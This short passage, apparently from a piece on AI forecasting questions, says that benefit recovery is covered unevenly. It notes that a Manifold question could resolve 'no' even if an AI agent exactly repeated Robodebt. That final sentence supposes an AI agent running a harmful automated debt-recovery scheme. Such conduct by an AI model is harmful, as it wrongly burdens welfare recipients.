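Coverage varies most for benefit recovery. European lawmakers named it, but it could hardly have counted under the forecasting questions. For example, the Manifold question could still resolve to "no" if an AI agent repeated Robodebt exactly.
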